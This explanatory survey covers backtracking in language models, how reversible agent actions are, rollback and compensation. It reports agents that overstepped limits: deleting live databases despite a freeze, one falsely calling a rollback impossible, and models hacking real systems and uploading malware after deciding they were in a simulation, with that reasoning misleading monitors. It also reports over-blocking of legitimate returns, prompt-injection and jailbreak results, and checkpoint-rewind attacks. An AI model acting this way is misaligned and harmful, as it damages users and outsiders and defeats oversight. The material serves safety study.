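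About 1,400 of the pairs came from safety data and 12,300 from general conversation. The first stage alone achieved little because the models hardly ever used the token, but they used it often after both stages. The table shows the results on 1,033 risky prompts.

| Model | Unsafe answers, same training without resets | Unsafe answers with resets | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
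| Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

The models reset far more often than the comparison models gave unsafe answers, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets discarded harmless openings. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first word that was not discarded, and the system delivered 12 per cent fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of this slowdown at a similar level of safety, but making it much less probable doubled the share of unsafe answers. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

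The advantage of resets grew when the software sampled tokens instead of always picking the most probable one. Llama 3 8B then gave unsafe answers to 14.4 per cent of the prompts without resets and 2.8 per cent with them. A malicious user could still raise the odds of an unsafe answer by repeating a prompt. Over ten attempts per prompt, the model gave at least one unsafe answer to 16 per cent of the prompts with resets and 66 per cent without. Prompts designed to break the model's safety training also worked less often when the model could reset, but the most effective kind still succeeded more than a third of the time.

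### Removing only the faulty passage

Starting again is wasteful if the model has written three good pages and one offensive sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, trained models to replace only that sentence. The model writes a special token to signal a correction, copies out the faulty passage to identify what should be removed, writes a second special token and then gives the replacement. In one of their examples, an answer about good leaders says "He is smart and confident", and the correction changes "He is" to "They are".

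Gemma 2 27B wrote the 128,000 questions and answers for the training data, including the harmful passages and their replacements. Each kind of fault has its own pair of special tokens, so an operator can make one kind of correction rarer or switch it off. A medical researcher, for instance, might not want the model to retract medical information.

Sel, Li and colleagues tested BSAFE on 100 answers that began well and turned harmful partway through. Gemma 2 9B continued the harmful content in 52 per cent of cases with ordinary training, 45 per cent with a reset method and 9 per cent with BSAFE. The test answers have the same structure as BSAFE's training examples, which probably helped it.

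Some of the same researchers tried to fix two weaknesses in BSAFE. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, reported that BSAFE's training data made models worse at ordinary conversation. A judge preferred the answers of a normally trained model 72 per cent of the time. They therefore built new data by taking good answers from the model they wanted to train and inserting a harmful passage into each, so they knew exactly where the fault began and how the answer should continue after it. With this data, the judge preferred each model's answers almost equally often.

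The other weakness is that copying out the faulty passage takes time. In the new method, the model writes only two special tokens, one for the category of the fault and one for the number of tokens to delete. This saved an average of 73 tokens per correction, or roughly three seconds on a typical server. The faulty tokens are deleted from a small output buffer but, as with the reset token, stay in the model's context.

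After training on 300,000 such examples, the models continued training on their own answers. A language-model critic checked each answer for violations and determined the reward.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Left a violation in the answer | −1 |
| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Deleted a violation and continued well | +1 |
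| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

These numbers determine how sure the model should be before it deletes. Let q be the probability that the latest passage is a violation, and suppose that the rest of the answer will be good either way. Deleting then earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and carrying on earns (1 − q) − q. Deleting is better if

q > 1.5/3.5 ≈ 0.43.

A model that maximises this reward will therefore delete some passages that are probably harmless. A larger penalty for needless deletions would raise the threshold for deletion.

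Sel and colleagues compared models that had only studied the examples with models that had also practised. When someone else had planted the harmful passage in the answer, both kinds did equally well, letting through 3 to 7 per cent. When the models wrote the whole answer to a harmful request themselves, those without practice gave harmful answers 14 to 17 per cent of the time and those with practice 1 to 2 per cent. The examples contained only planted faults, so it makes sense that the models needed practice to catch their own. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 0.3 percentage points of those of the normally trained models. The critic did not have to be very accurate, since harmful answers rose only to between 2 and 4 per cent when it was right 82 per cent of the time instead of about 98.

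### Choosing where to cut

The place where a fault becomes visible may come long after the place where the text went wrong. Suppose an answer is 100 tokens long and a judge objects at token 90. If the software keeps the first t tokens, each new attempt costs 100 − t tokens and succeeds with probability V(t), the policy-relative recoverability of the part it keeps. If each attempt runs to the end before the judge rules on it, the expected number of tokens until one succeeds is

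(100 − t)/V(t).

The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Tokens kept | Chance of success per attempt | Tokens per attempt | Expected tokens until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 100 | 111 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 80 | 89 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 60 | 67 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 40 | 133 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

The text goes wrong somewhere between tokens 40 and 60. The best place to cut is just before that point, and cutting too late is much worse than cutting too early. A method that always goes back a fixed distance, as CARE does, would return to token 50 here and might or might not avoid the error.

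*RBCBF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, chooses the point to return to based on the risk accumulated along the prefix. It is meant for prompts that lead the model to repeat the same violation after each return. After backtracking, it also adjusts the probabilities of the next tokens to satisfy several rules at once, an idea related to barrier functions in control theory. It reports fewer harmful answers than earlier backtracking methods and substantially fewer repeated violations.

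Mathematical reasoning shows more directly where texts go wrong, because a program can check the final answer. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed solutions by Qwen3 4B to problems from the 2026 AIME, cut each solution at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the solutions they present, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then fell sharply and stayed low, much as in the invented table.

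They then trained a very small network, with 130,000 parameters, to choose a good place to cut a failed solution by scoring its paragraph breaks. During training, the language model wrote eight new endings from each of up to eight breaks. The network learned to favour the breaks that led to more correct endings, so nobody had to mark where the error was.

Besides returning to a good point, the model needed something to make it take a different path. Jeon and colleagues tried inserting "Wait", an instruction or an unrelated word such as "Turtle" into the model's own text at the cut. None of these changed the success rate much. The same words worked far better as a new message from the user, and even an empty user message helped. This may be because the model treats words in its own text as part of its ongoing reasoning. The final system sends the message "Resolve this concisely."

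The comparison below averages the results of four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics tests. One method makes 32 independent attempts at each question. The other makes 16 attempts. If a second, small network rates an answer as probably wrong, this method cuts back that attempt and continues it from the cut, once.

| Measure | 32 attempts | 16 attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
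| Share of all answers that are correct | 37.1% | 55.3% |
| Questions with at least one correct answer | 53.5% | 71.3% |
| Questions where the highest-rated answer is correct | 52.0% | 63.0% |

The first row overstates the benefit of the corrections, because making more attempts does not raise the average quality of an attempt. The last row is closer to what a user would gain, and its improvement of 11 percentage points is still large. The learned cuts also did better than random cuts or starting again from the prompt, so the parts the system kept were worth keeping.

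However, much of the gain seems to come from finishing within the limit of 8,192 tokens per solution. On one test, Qwen3 4B used an average of 7,680 tokens per attempt, so many attempts must have run out of room before reaching an answer. Cutting a solution frees room, and the message includes a request to be brief. When Jeon and colleagues tripled the limit on three of the models, the improvement in the average disappeared for two of them and shrank to 7 percentage points for the third. They had not retrained the network for longer solutions, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, many of the failures probably resulted more from a lack of tokens than from the lack of a correct idea.

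### Writing the same fault again

Restoring an earlier state exactly leaves the chance of failure from that point unchanged. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will write the same text again. Sampling produces different text, but each new attempt has the same chance of success. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 67 per cent if each attempt has a 20 per cent chance, but only 23 per cent if each has a 5 per cent chance.

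For this reason, most of the methods change something besides the position. CARE can insert a self-criticism where the discarded text was, RBCBF alters the token probabilities, and Jeon and colleagues add a user message. With the reset token, the change is the discarded text itself, which stays in the model's context. Zhang and colleagues assumed at most one reset per answer, which let them train the models with existing methods. They found that answers after a reset were almost always safe. This may not carry over to mathematics, because a refusal is easy to write and can nearly always replace a harmful beginning, while a wrong proof has no such standard replacement.

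### Faults that go unnoticed

Backtracking only helps if the model or a monitor notices that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that unsafe text is often easy to recognise once generated, but that invented facts and reasoning errors may be harder to spot.

*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) describes a small language model, with 100 or 300 million parameters, that writes with a cursor and can insert a token, move, delete or stop. To teach it to delete, Diab added wrong tokens to the training data at about one position in twenty. Each was taken from nearby in the same text and followed immediately by its deletion and the right token. The trained model deleted an accidentally repeated token with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87, and a correct token with a probability of 0.01 to 0.04. But it rarely caught a wrong token that was plausible in context. Larger models will catch more, but the errors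 that matter most in a long argument are also the plausible ones.

An external warning can make a model reconsider. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) inserted signals of uncertainty into mathematical solutions and searched the continuations for words such as "wait", "mistake" or "recalculate". Depending on the condition, these words appeared in 3.8 to 46.7 per cent of a Qwen model's continuations and 17.3 to 92.3 per cent of a Llama model's. A manual check of 100 matches found that 94 were genuine reconsiderations. According to the paper's full title, however, the models "fail to self-monitor in situ". This favours designs in which a separate monitor flags problems, as in CARE and in Jeon and colleagues' system.

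### Depending on the chance to retract

When a model can delete its mistakes, training gives it less incentive to avoid them. In the reward table above, an answer with a well-corrected violation gets the same reward as an answer that never contained one. The practice stage therefore provides no direct incentive to avoid the violation in the first place, beyond the risk that a correction goes badly.

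Sel and colleagues measured how much their trained model depended on deletion by blocking the special tokens.

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24% |
| Practice with deletion | 1% |
| Same model, deletion blocked only in the middle of an answer | 7% |
| Same model, deletion blocked throughout | 18% |

With deletion blocked, the model was still somewhat safer than one with ordinary training, so it had learned to avoid some violations, but most of the improvement was gone. Running such a model in a program that streams every token or ignores the special tokens could therefore remove most of the protection, even if the model is unchanged. A developer could reduce this dependence on deletion by rewarding a corrected answer slightly less than a clean one, and could test for it by measuring safety with deletion blocked before release.

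## Irreversible actions and when to commit to them

Deleting a sent email from an agent's context does not remove it from the recipient's inbox. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) therefore divides an agent's state into two parts. The *epistemic state* is the agent's context, including what it has read and concluded, and software can always restore it by cutting the context back to an earlier point. The *world state* is what the agent's actions have changed elsewhere, which the agent may be unable to reverse. Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world state.

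| Class | Effect on the world | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | None | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | No exact undo, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

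The classes matter when a user changes a request halfway through, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. An agent that has only read restaurant websites has nothing to undo. If it has booked a table, it may have to pay a cancellation fee, and if it has made a nonrefundable payment, it cannot fully satisfy the new request. These consequences follow from the definitions of the classes, and a better model can't reduce them once the agent has acted. They can be reduced only if the tools offer better ways to undo actions or the agent postpones the steps that are hard to undo.

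Zhai and colleagues tested such changes of plan with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps. Each change contradicted the first compensable action the agent had taken. A second model rated the results from 1 to 5. Agents that knew about the change from the start averaged 3.79. Agents that learned of it later averaged 3.07 if they compensated for the conflicting step and continued, 3.17 if they undid what they could and started again, and 1.99 if they ignored the change. Learning of the change late therefore lowered the average score by 0.6 to 0.7 points even when agents compensated or started again, which gives a rough idea of what an agent could gain by waiting for the user's final wishes.

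### Five classes and three requirements

Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count an email to an outsider as irreversible, because the recipient may remember or use what it said. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
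2. The person or program responsible for the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An online shop's log of old prices may meet the first requirement but fail the others if the agent can't edit prices or customers have already ordered at the wrong ones. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. The examples below come from their registry of tools, and several involve Git, a program that records successive versions of a project.

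| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Showing pending changes in Git | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Saving a version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing Git's list of changes to save | Ask each time |
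| R4 | Irreversible | Running a command that changes database records | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The right class for an action often depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three browsers restored text from a more elaborate editor.

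Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The registry puts 333 of them in R0 and 115 in R4. A program looks up the class of each proposed action, adjusts it if a rule covers the particular request, and treats unknown tools as R4. It requires a person's approval before any action in R2 to R4.

AI systems helped to draft the registry, and the human check was weak. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable in the registry, but Sufi placed only two tools in that class. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The differences matter because the suggested policy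 lets an agent make only restorable changes without prior approval.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to see when different rules would have required approval. Some runs contained attacks, in which someone had planted text in an email or web page to make the agent do something harmful. The harmful action could be identified in 29 successful attacks. Once the agent has read data, their program's *session guard* requires approval for any action that might send data to an unapproved destination. This includes fetching a web page, because the address can contain stolen information.

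| Rule | Harmful actions that would need approval (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The guard covered 11 more attacks than the simple read/write rule, with nine more requests. When Waghmare and Sufi treated fetching a web page as ordinary reading instead of a possible leak, the guard lost all 11 and coverage fell back to 18. The result supports watching for leaks, but it gives little evidence that five classes work better than two. They left out another 18 successful attacks that they could not tie to a particular action. The replay also can't show whether a reviewer would have refused the harmful actions.

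### Undoing someone else's work

Restoring an earlier state may destroy what other people have done since, even if the copy of that state is complete. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, sometimes followed by a second edit from a colleague, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Each result held in all four versions of the file they tested.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the old file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
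|---|---|---|---|
| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Changes nothing | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

In a similar test, the agent saved a version in Git and a colleague then saved another. The usual undo command steps back by one version, so it removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. In SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table erased the colleague's row, but the database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery would have passed a test that only compared the database with its original state.

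An action that can be undone at first can therefore become harder to undo as other people build on it. This is a reason to check an agent's work soon after it acts. The experiments do not show how often such losses occur in practice, because Waghmare and Sufi chose small local cases to test particular claims and did not let two people edit at the same moment. Separate test software made the backups and merged the files, which their classifier doesn't do.

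### Searching for an undo before acting

A registry states in advance how reversible each tool is. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead look for a specific way to undo a proposed action before allowing it. A person first writes down which tools can undo which others, under what conditions and at what loss. For each proposed change, POLAR then does the following:

1. It reads the current state from the database and the record of the agent's actions.
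2. It searches the list for a sequence of actions that would undo the change.
3. It scores each step of this sequence between 0 and 1, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. It blocks the change if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

An exact undo scores w, the list author's confidence. An undo that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Compensation scores w × (1 − loss), and irreversible actions score 0.

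Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change involves reserving a seat, which the agent can release exactly (w = 1), and paying for it, which the agent can reverse with a loss of 0.1 (w = 0.95). The steps score 1 and 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The sequence takes the lower score, 0.855, and POLAR allows the change. If the change also sends the passenger's details to another company, the score drops to 0. Using the lowest score means one irreversible effect is enough to block a change, but it ignores accumulated losses, so ten payments that each lose a tenth of their value score the same as one.

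POLAR does not try out the sequence or fully simulate the state after the action, so an undo that appears to be available may fail. Kang and colleagues tested it on simulated customer service with six models, with 150 attempts per combination of model and industry. The table shows changes in the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Industry | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
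|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 | 0.119 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 | 0.242 |
| Telecoms | 3 of 6 | 0.053 | 0.060 |

The four models that improved on the airline tasks were the weaker ones, and the search for an undo may not explain their gains. In one comparison, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of undo except exact undos. Their airline list contained no exact undos, so this version refused almost every change. It raised the score of Qwen3 8B by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent that often makes the wrong change can score higher by making no changes. Task scores also do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

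### The value of waiting

Whether an agent should take an irreversible step now depends on what it might learn by waiting. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of wild land, which later generations may be unable to restore. Keeping the land wild leaves both options open, and this has a value of its own if information about the land's worth will arrive later. This is true even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

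Suppose an agent has to reduce a company's storage costs and finds an old disk that nobody seems to use. The disk costs €100 a month to rent. There is a 40 per cent chance that it holds files worth €400 that the company will need next month. Otherwise its files are worthless. The agent can ask the owner, who will reply in a month. Counting the rent saved and the value of any files kept, the plans compare as follows.

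| Plan | First month | Second month, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the disk now | €100 | €100 | €200 |
| Keep it for both months | €0 | 0.4 × €400 = €160 | €160 |
| Wait for the reply, then decide | €0 | 0.4 × €400 + 0.6 × €100 = €220 | €220 |

An agent that compared only the first two plans would delete the disk. Waiting is better than either, because the agent can then keep the disk if the files matter and delete it if they do not. The *option value* is the difference between choosing after learning the answer and choosing without it:

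option value = E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete]) = 220 − 160 = €60

E is the average over the possible answers, and the amounts are for the second month. Without new information, deleting the disk now would be €40 better than keeping it. The option value is more than €40, so the agent should wait.

The answer depends on how likely the owner is to reply. If the probability of a reply is q, waiting is worth €(160 + 60q), which exceeds €200 only if q is above two thirds. If a reply is less likely than that, the agent loses value by waiting.

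The best outcome comes from a host that keeps deleted disks for a month at no charge, because the agent can then delete the disk immediately and restore it if the owner objects. This saves €100 in the first month and is worth €220 on average in the second, for a total of €320. The agent doesn't have to choose between speed and caution, as long as the host can actually restore the disk.

### Penalties for losing options

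To calculate an option value, an agent needs to know how much each option may be worth. Some researchers have tried to make agents careful without that knowledge, by penalising actions that change what remains possible.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It compares the states an agent could reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing. Let R(x, s) be γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to get from x to s and γ is slightly below 1, or zero if the agent can't get there at all. If b is the state after doing nothing and x the state after the action, then

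penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(x, s)).

For example, a file can be in place, archived or deleted. Archiving, unpacking and deleting it each take one step, and γ is 0.9.

| State s | R after doing nothing | R after archiving | R after deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its place | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the archive | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Gone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | | **0.03** | **0.63** |

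Archiving costs little because one step reverses it. Deletion loses two of the three states for good.

If the penalty compares the present with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have carried it to destruction. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step.

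*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency* (2020), looks at goals rather than states. The agent receives a set of extra goals, which may be random, and estimates how well it could achieve each of them from its present position. With Qᵢ(x, a) for the estimated score on goal i after taking action a in state x,

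penalty = average over the goals i of |Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, do nothing)|.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as much as losses, so attainable utility preservation discourages acquiring power as well as destruction. For example, it would penalise an agent for giving itself administrator rights, because the agent could then achieve many more goals. Relative reachability would not penalise this, because the agent loses no options.

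Both methods were developed for small simulated worlds. An agent with access to a company's systems can't list every state it might reach, so it would need estimates, which may be wrong for rare and serious losses. With equal weights, relative reachability treats losing a worthless file like losing the only copy of the accounts. Someone still has to set the size of the penalty relative to the task's reward, and if the penalty is too large, the agent does nothing.

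### When caution is the mistake

Waiting can also be irreversible. In the earlier database migration, an agent that kept asking questions into the evening would have run out of time to copy the records before the old server shut down. An agent should therefore check "do nothing" as it would any other possible action.

Many irreversible actions are what the user wants. A finished report has to reach its readers, and a migration may have to end with the deletion of the old database. In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, even though customers may legitimately request them. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges, and the average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues think these refusals are a plausible cause of the drop. Irreversibility is a reason to make any check that could still change the decision, but once no such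 check remains, waiting delays the work without improving the decision.

Asking a person for approval moves the decision to someone who may know more, but people tire of repeated questions, and a reviewer who approves hundreds of harmless actions may start to approve everything. Waghmare and Sufi did not measure this effect, but they did count requests. In their replay, the session guard would have asked 1.6 times per run on average when there was no attack. Only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs that had succeeded would have finished without a request. Asking only about severe actions would have reduced the requests by 43 per cent, but it would have covered 9 of the 29 attacks instead of all 29. This narrower rule would stop more attacks only if reviewers became more than three times as likely to spot a harmful action when they received fewer requests.

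### Deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had imposed a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent acknowledged running commands without permission.

The agent also misjudged whether the data could be restored. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, quotes a 19 July post by Lemkin saying that Replit had called a rollback "impossible in this case". Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked. An agent's statement about what it can undo is a prediction, and here it was too pessimistic. A user who believes such a prediction and gives up can permanently lose something that was recoverable. The opposite error is worse before an action,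 because an agent that wrongly expects to be able to restore something has less reason to hesitate.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation would prevent the agent from deleting a live database even if it ignored its instructions.

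A similar case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups with a single command, causing a 30-hour outage. Backups offer little protection against a command that can also delete them. The hosting company, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

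Railway used to give people who deleted a database through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but a program that sent the request directly got no such window. Customers therefore couldn't reverse an agent's deletion themselves. Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours. A change of this kind made immediate deletion the best plan in the storage example.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live system for a test system, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case in which the damage came from an attempted undo. The agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted its contents to reverse an earlier error. Deleting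 a file that one has just created is a standard example of an exact undo, but only if it is the right file, so an undo command needs the same checks as any other action.

### Real systems taken for simulations

In a simulation, an agent can usually attack a computer or delete a database without lasting harm. Its judgement about what is irreversible therefore depends on whether it thinks its surroundings are real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. They were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

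In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful program to PyPI, a public software library. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that the program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords the model obtained and used. PyPI removed the program, but this did not undo what had already happened on those systems. Under Waghmare and Sufi's third requirement, exact restoration was impossible once an outsider had received the program.

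Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it saw was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or behaviour. It had revised this view by September, after its researchers reran the model from points in the record while making it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty setup.

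The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. An internal research model broke into a real system, realised that it was real and stopped. But it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time partly by chance.

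An agent can have good reason to hold back even when it is unsure whether its surroundings are real. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 in a simulation but does harm of 1,000 on a real system. Acting is then worthwhile on average only if the chance that the system is real is below about 0.1 per cent. Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. But the step needed to be acceptable in both cases, and publishing a harmful program would not be.

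Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The reasoning also misled these monitors into treating the environment as simulated, so they missed the Mythos 5 incident. A rule requiring approval for every upload to a public library would not depend on whether the environment seemed simulated. However, the system enforcing it would have to recognise uploads, which is difficult when an agent can write and run its own programs.

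## Rollback and compensation after an agent has acted

An agent that discovers a mistake after acting can repair it in two ways. *Rollback* restores an earlier saved state, called a *checkpoint*, and the agent continues from there. *Compensation* leaves the original action in place and adds another that offsets the damage, such as a refund. Rollback works only on what the system has saved and can write back, while compensation also works on other people's systems.

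### What a checkpoint has to save

Suppose an agent is changing how an online shop calculates its prices. It has edited some files, started a server that runs the new program and emailed a supplier. If a system undoes only some of these changes, it can leave the agent in a situation that never existed before.

| Part of the state | In the example | What happens if only this part stays as it was |
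|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model has read and written | The agent relies on edits that are no longer there |
| Files | The edited program | The faulty edits remain, but the agent doesn't remember making them |
| Processes | The running server and its memory | The server keeps charging the discarded prices |
| External records | The supplier's inbox | The agent may send the email again |

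Ordinary version-control tools can save the files, but *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that this loses the memory of running programs, so the agent has to restart them. In one test, a restore took 14.2 seconds, of which 4 per cent was spent copying the files back, 45 per cent restarting the agent and reloading its indexes, and 51 per cent repeating its earlier actions. Two systems that saved a whole simulated computer, memory included, restored it in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, but the agent had to wait 0.8 to 1.1 seconds for each save. *Planarian* (2026) copies both the files and every running process in the agent's *sandbox*, the closed-off environment in which it works. None of these methods can recall an email the agent has already sent to a supplier.

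Agents that run for months accumulate more state, such as preferences, permissions, passwords and unfinished commitments, which they carry from one session to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on such agents and found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving this state rather than recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability. Rollback is also harder for these agents, because correcting one false note does not correct the summaries and decisions the agent has since derived from it.

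### The Saga pattern

Database designers faced this problem long before language models existed. An ordinary database transaction happens completely or not at all, so if one step fails, the database discards the others before anyone sees them. To do this, it usually locks the records it is using, which is impractical when a job takes days or involves several companies.

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long job into short transactions T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each takes effect immediately and is paired with a compensating transaction C₁, C₂, C₃. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁, in reverse order because later steps may build on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has opened an account and paid money into it must withdraw the money before it can close the account.

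Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to groups of language-model agents. In their example, the agents book a train, a hotel and a flight for one trip. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and the train. By then a model may have forgotten the earlier bookings, so SagaLLM keeps three records outside the model's context:

- the data of the task, such as the bookings
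- a log of every operation, including the action that would reverse it
- a graph of which operations depend on which others

When a step fails, the software follows the graph to find what it must compensate. Separate agents with short contexts check the work at critical points, because Chang and Geng do not trust a model to validate its own output.

Chang and Geng describe the result as a return to the original state, but that is true only if every compensation is exact. Cancelling the hotel may cost a fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. A compensation can also fail, for instance if the cancellation deadline has passed. A saga therefore makes a job recoverable only if, after every completed step, the remaining compensations lead to an acceptable end. This is a reason to put a nonrefundable step last, where no later failure can require undoing it.

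STRATUS, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services, uses restoration instead. According to the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), it rolls the service back to a safe state whenever a repair fails. A failed repair should therefore leave the service no worse than before, and the agents can try another. On two benchmarks, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Restoration suits this job because the agents control the settings they change, although restoring those settings does not recover sales lost in the meantime.

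### Paying twice after a restore

Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can cause harm if the agent then repeats an action that the restore did not undo. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to a man called Bob. The agent attaches a random reference number so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and pay only once. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which crashes the agent with a malformed reply. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent's context no longer contains the payment, so it pays again with a new reference number, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

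The bank's protection depends on a program repeating its request exactly, which language models often fail to do. Even when the software always picks the most probable token, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a restore can make an agent repeat a payment, using a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3 32B. All ten runs with a restore paid twice, and none of the ten runs without one did. This shows that the restore caused the duplicates, but not how often they happen in practice. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of unwanted side effects for every one, including repeated charges and emails. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

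Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also bring back a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use code. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment of approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts of this kind succeeded when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but the server rejected all such attempts when it kept a list of used codes.

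In both cases, the restore erased the agent's record of something that had happened. Some records therefore have to stay outside the checkpoint. *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps its log of external effects when it restores an agent, and removes expired or revoked permissions when it starts a new copy from a checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) treats such persistent effects as one of four sources of security failures after a rollback, along with the agent's internal state, its external context and replays that differ from the original run.

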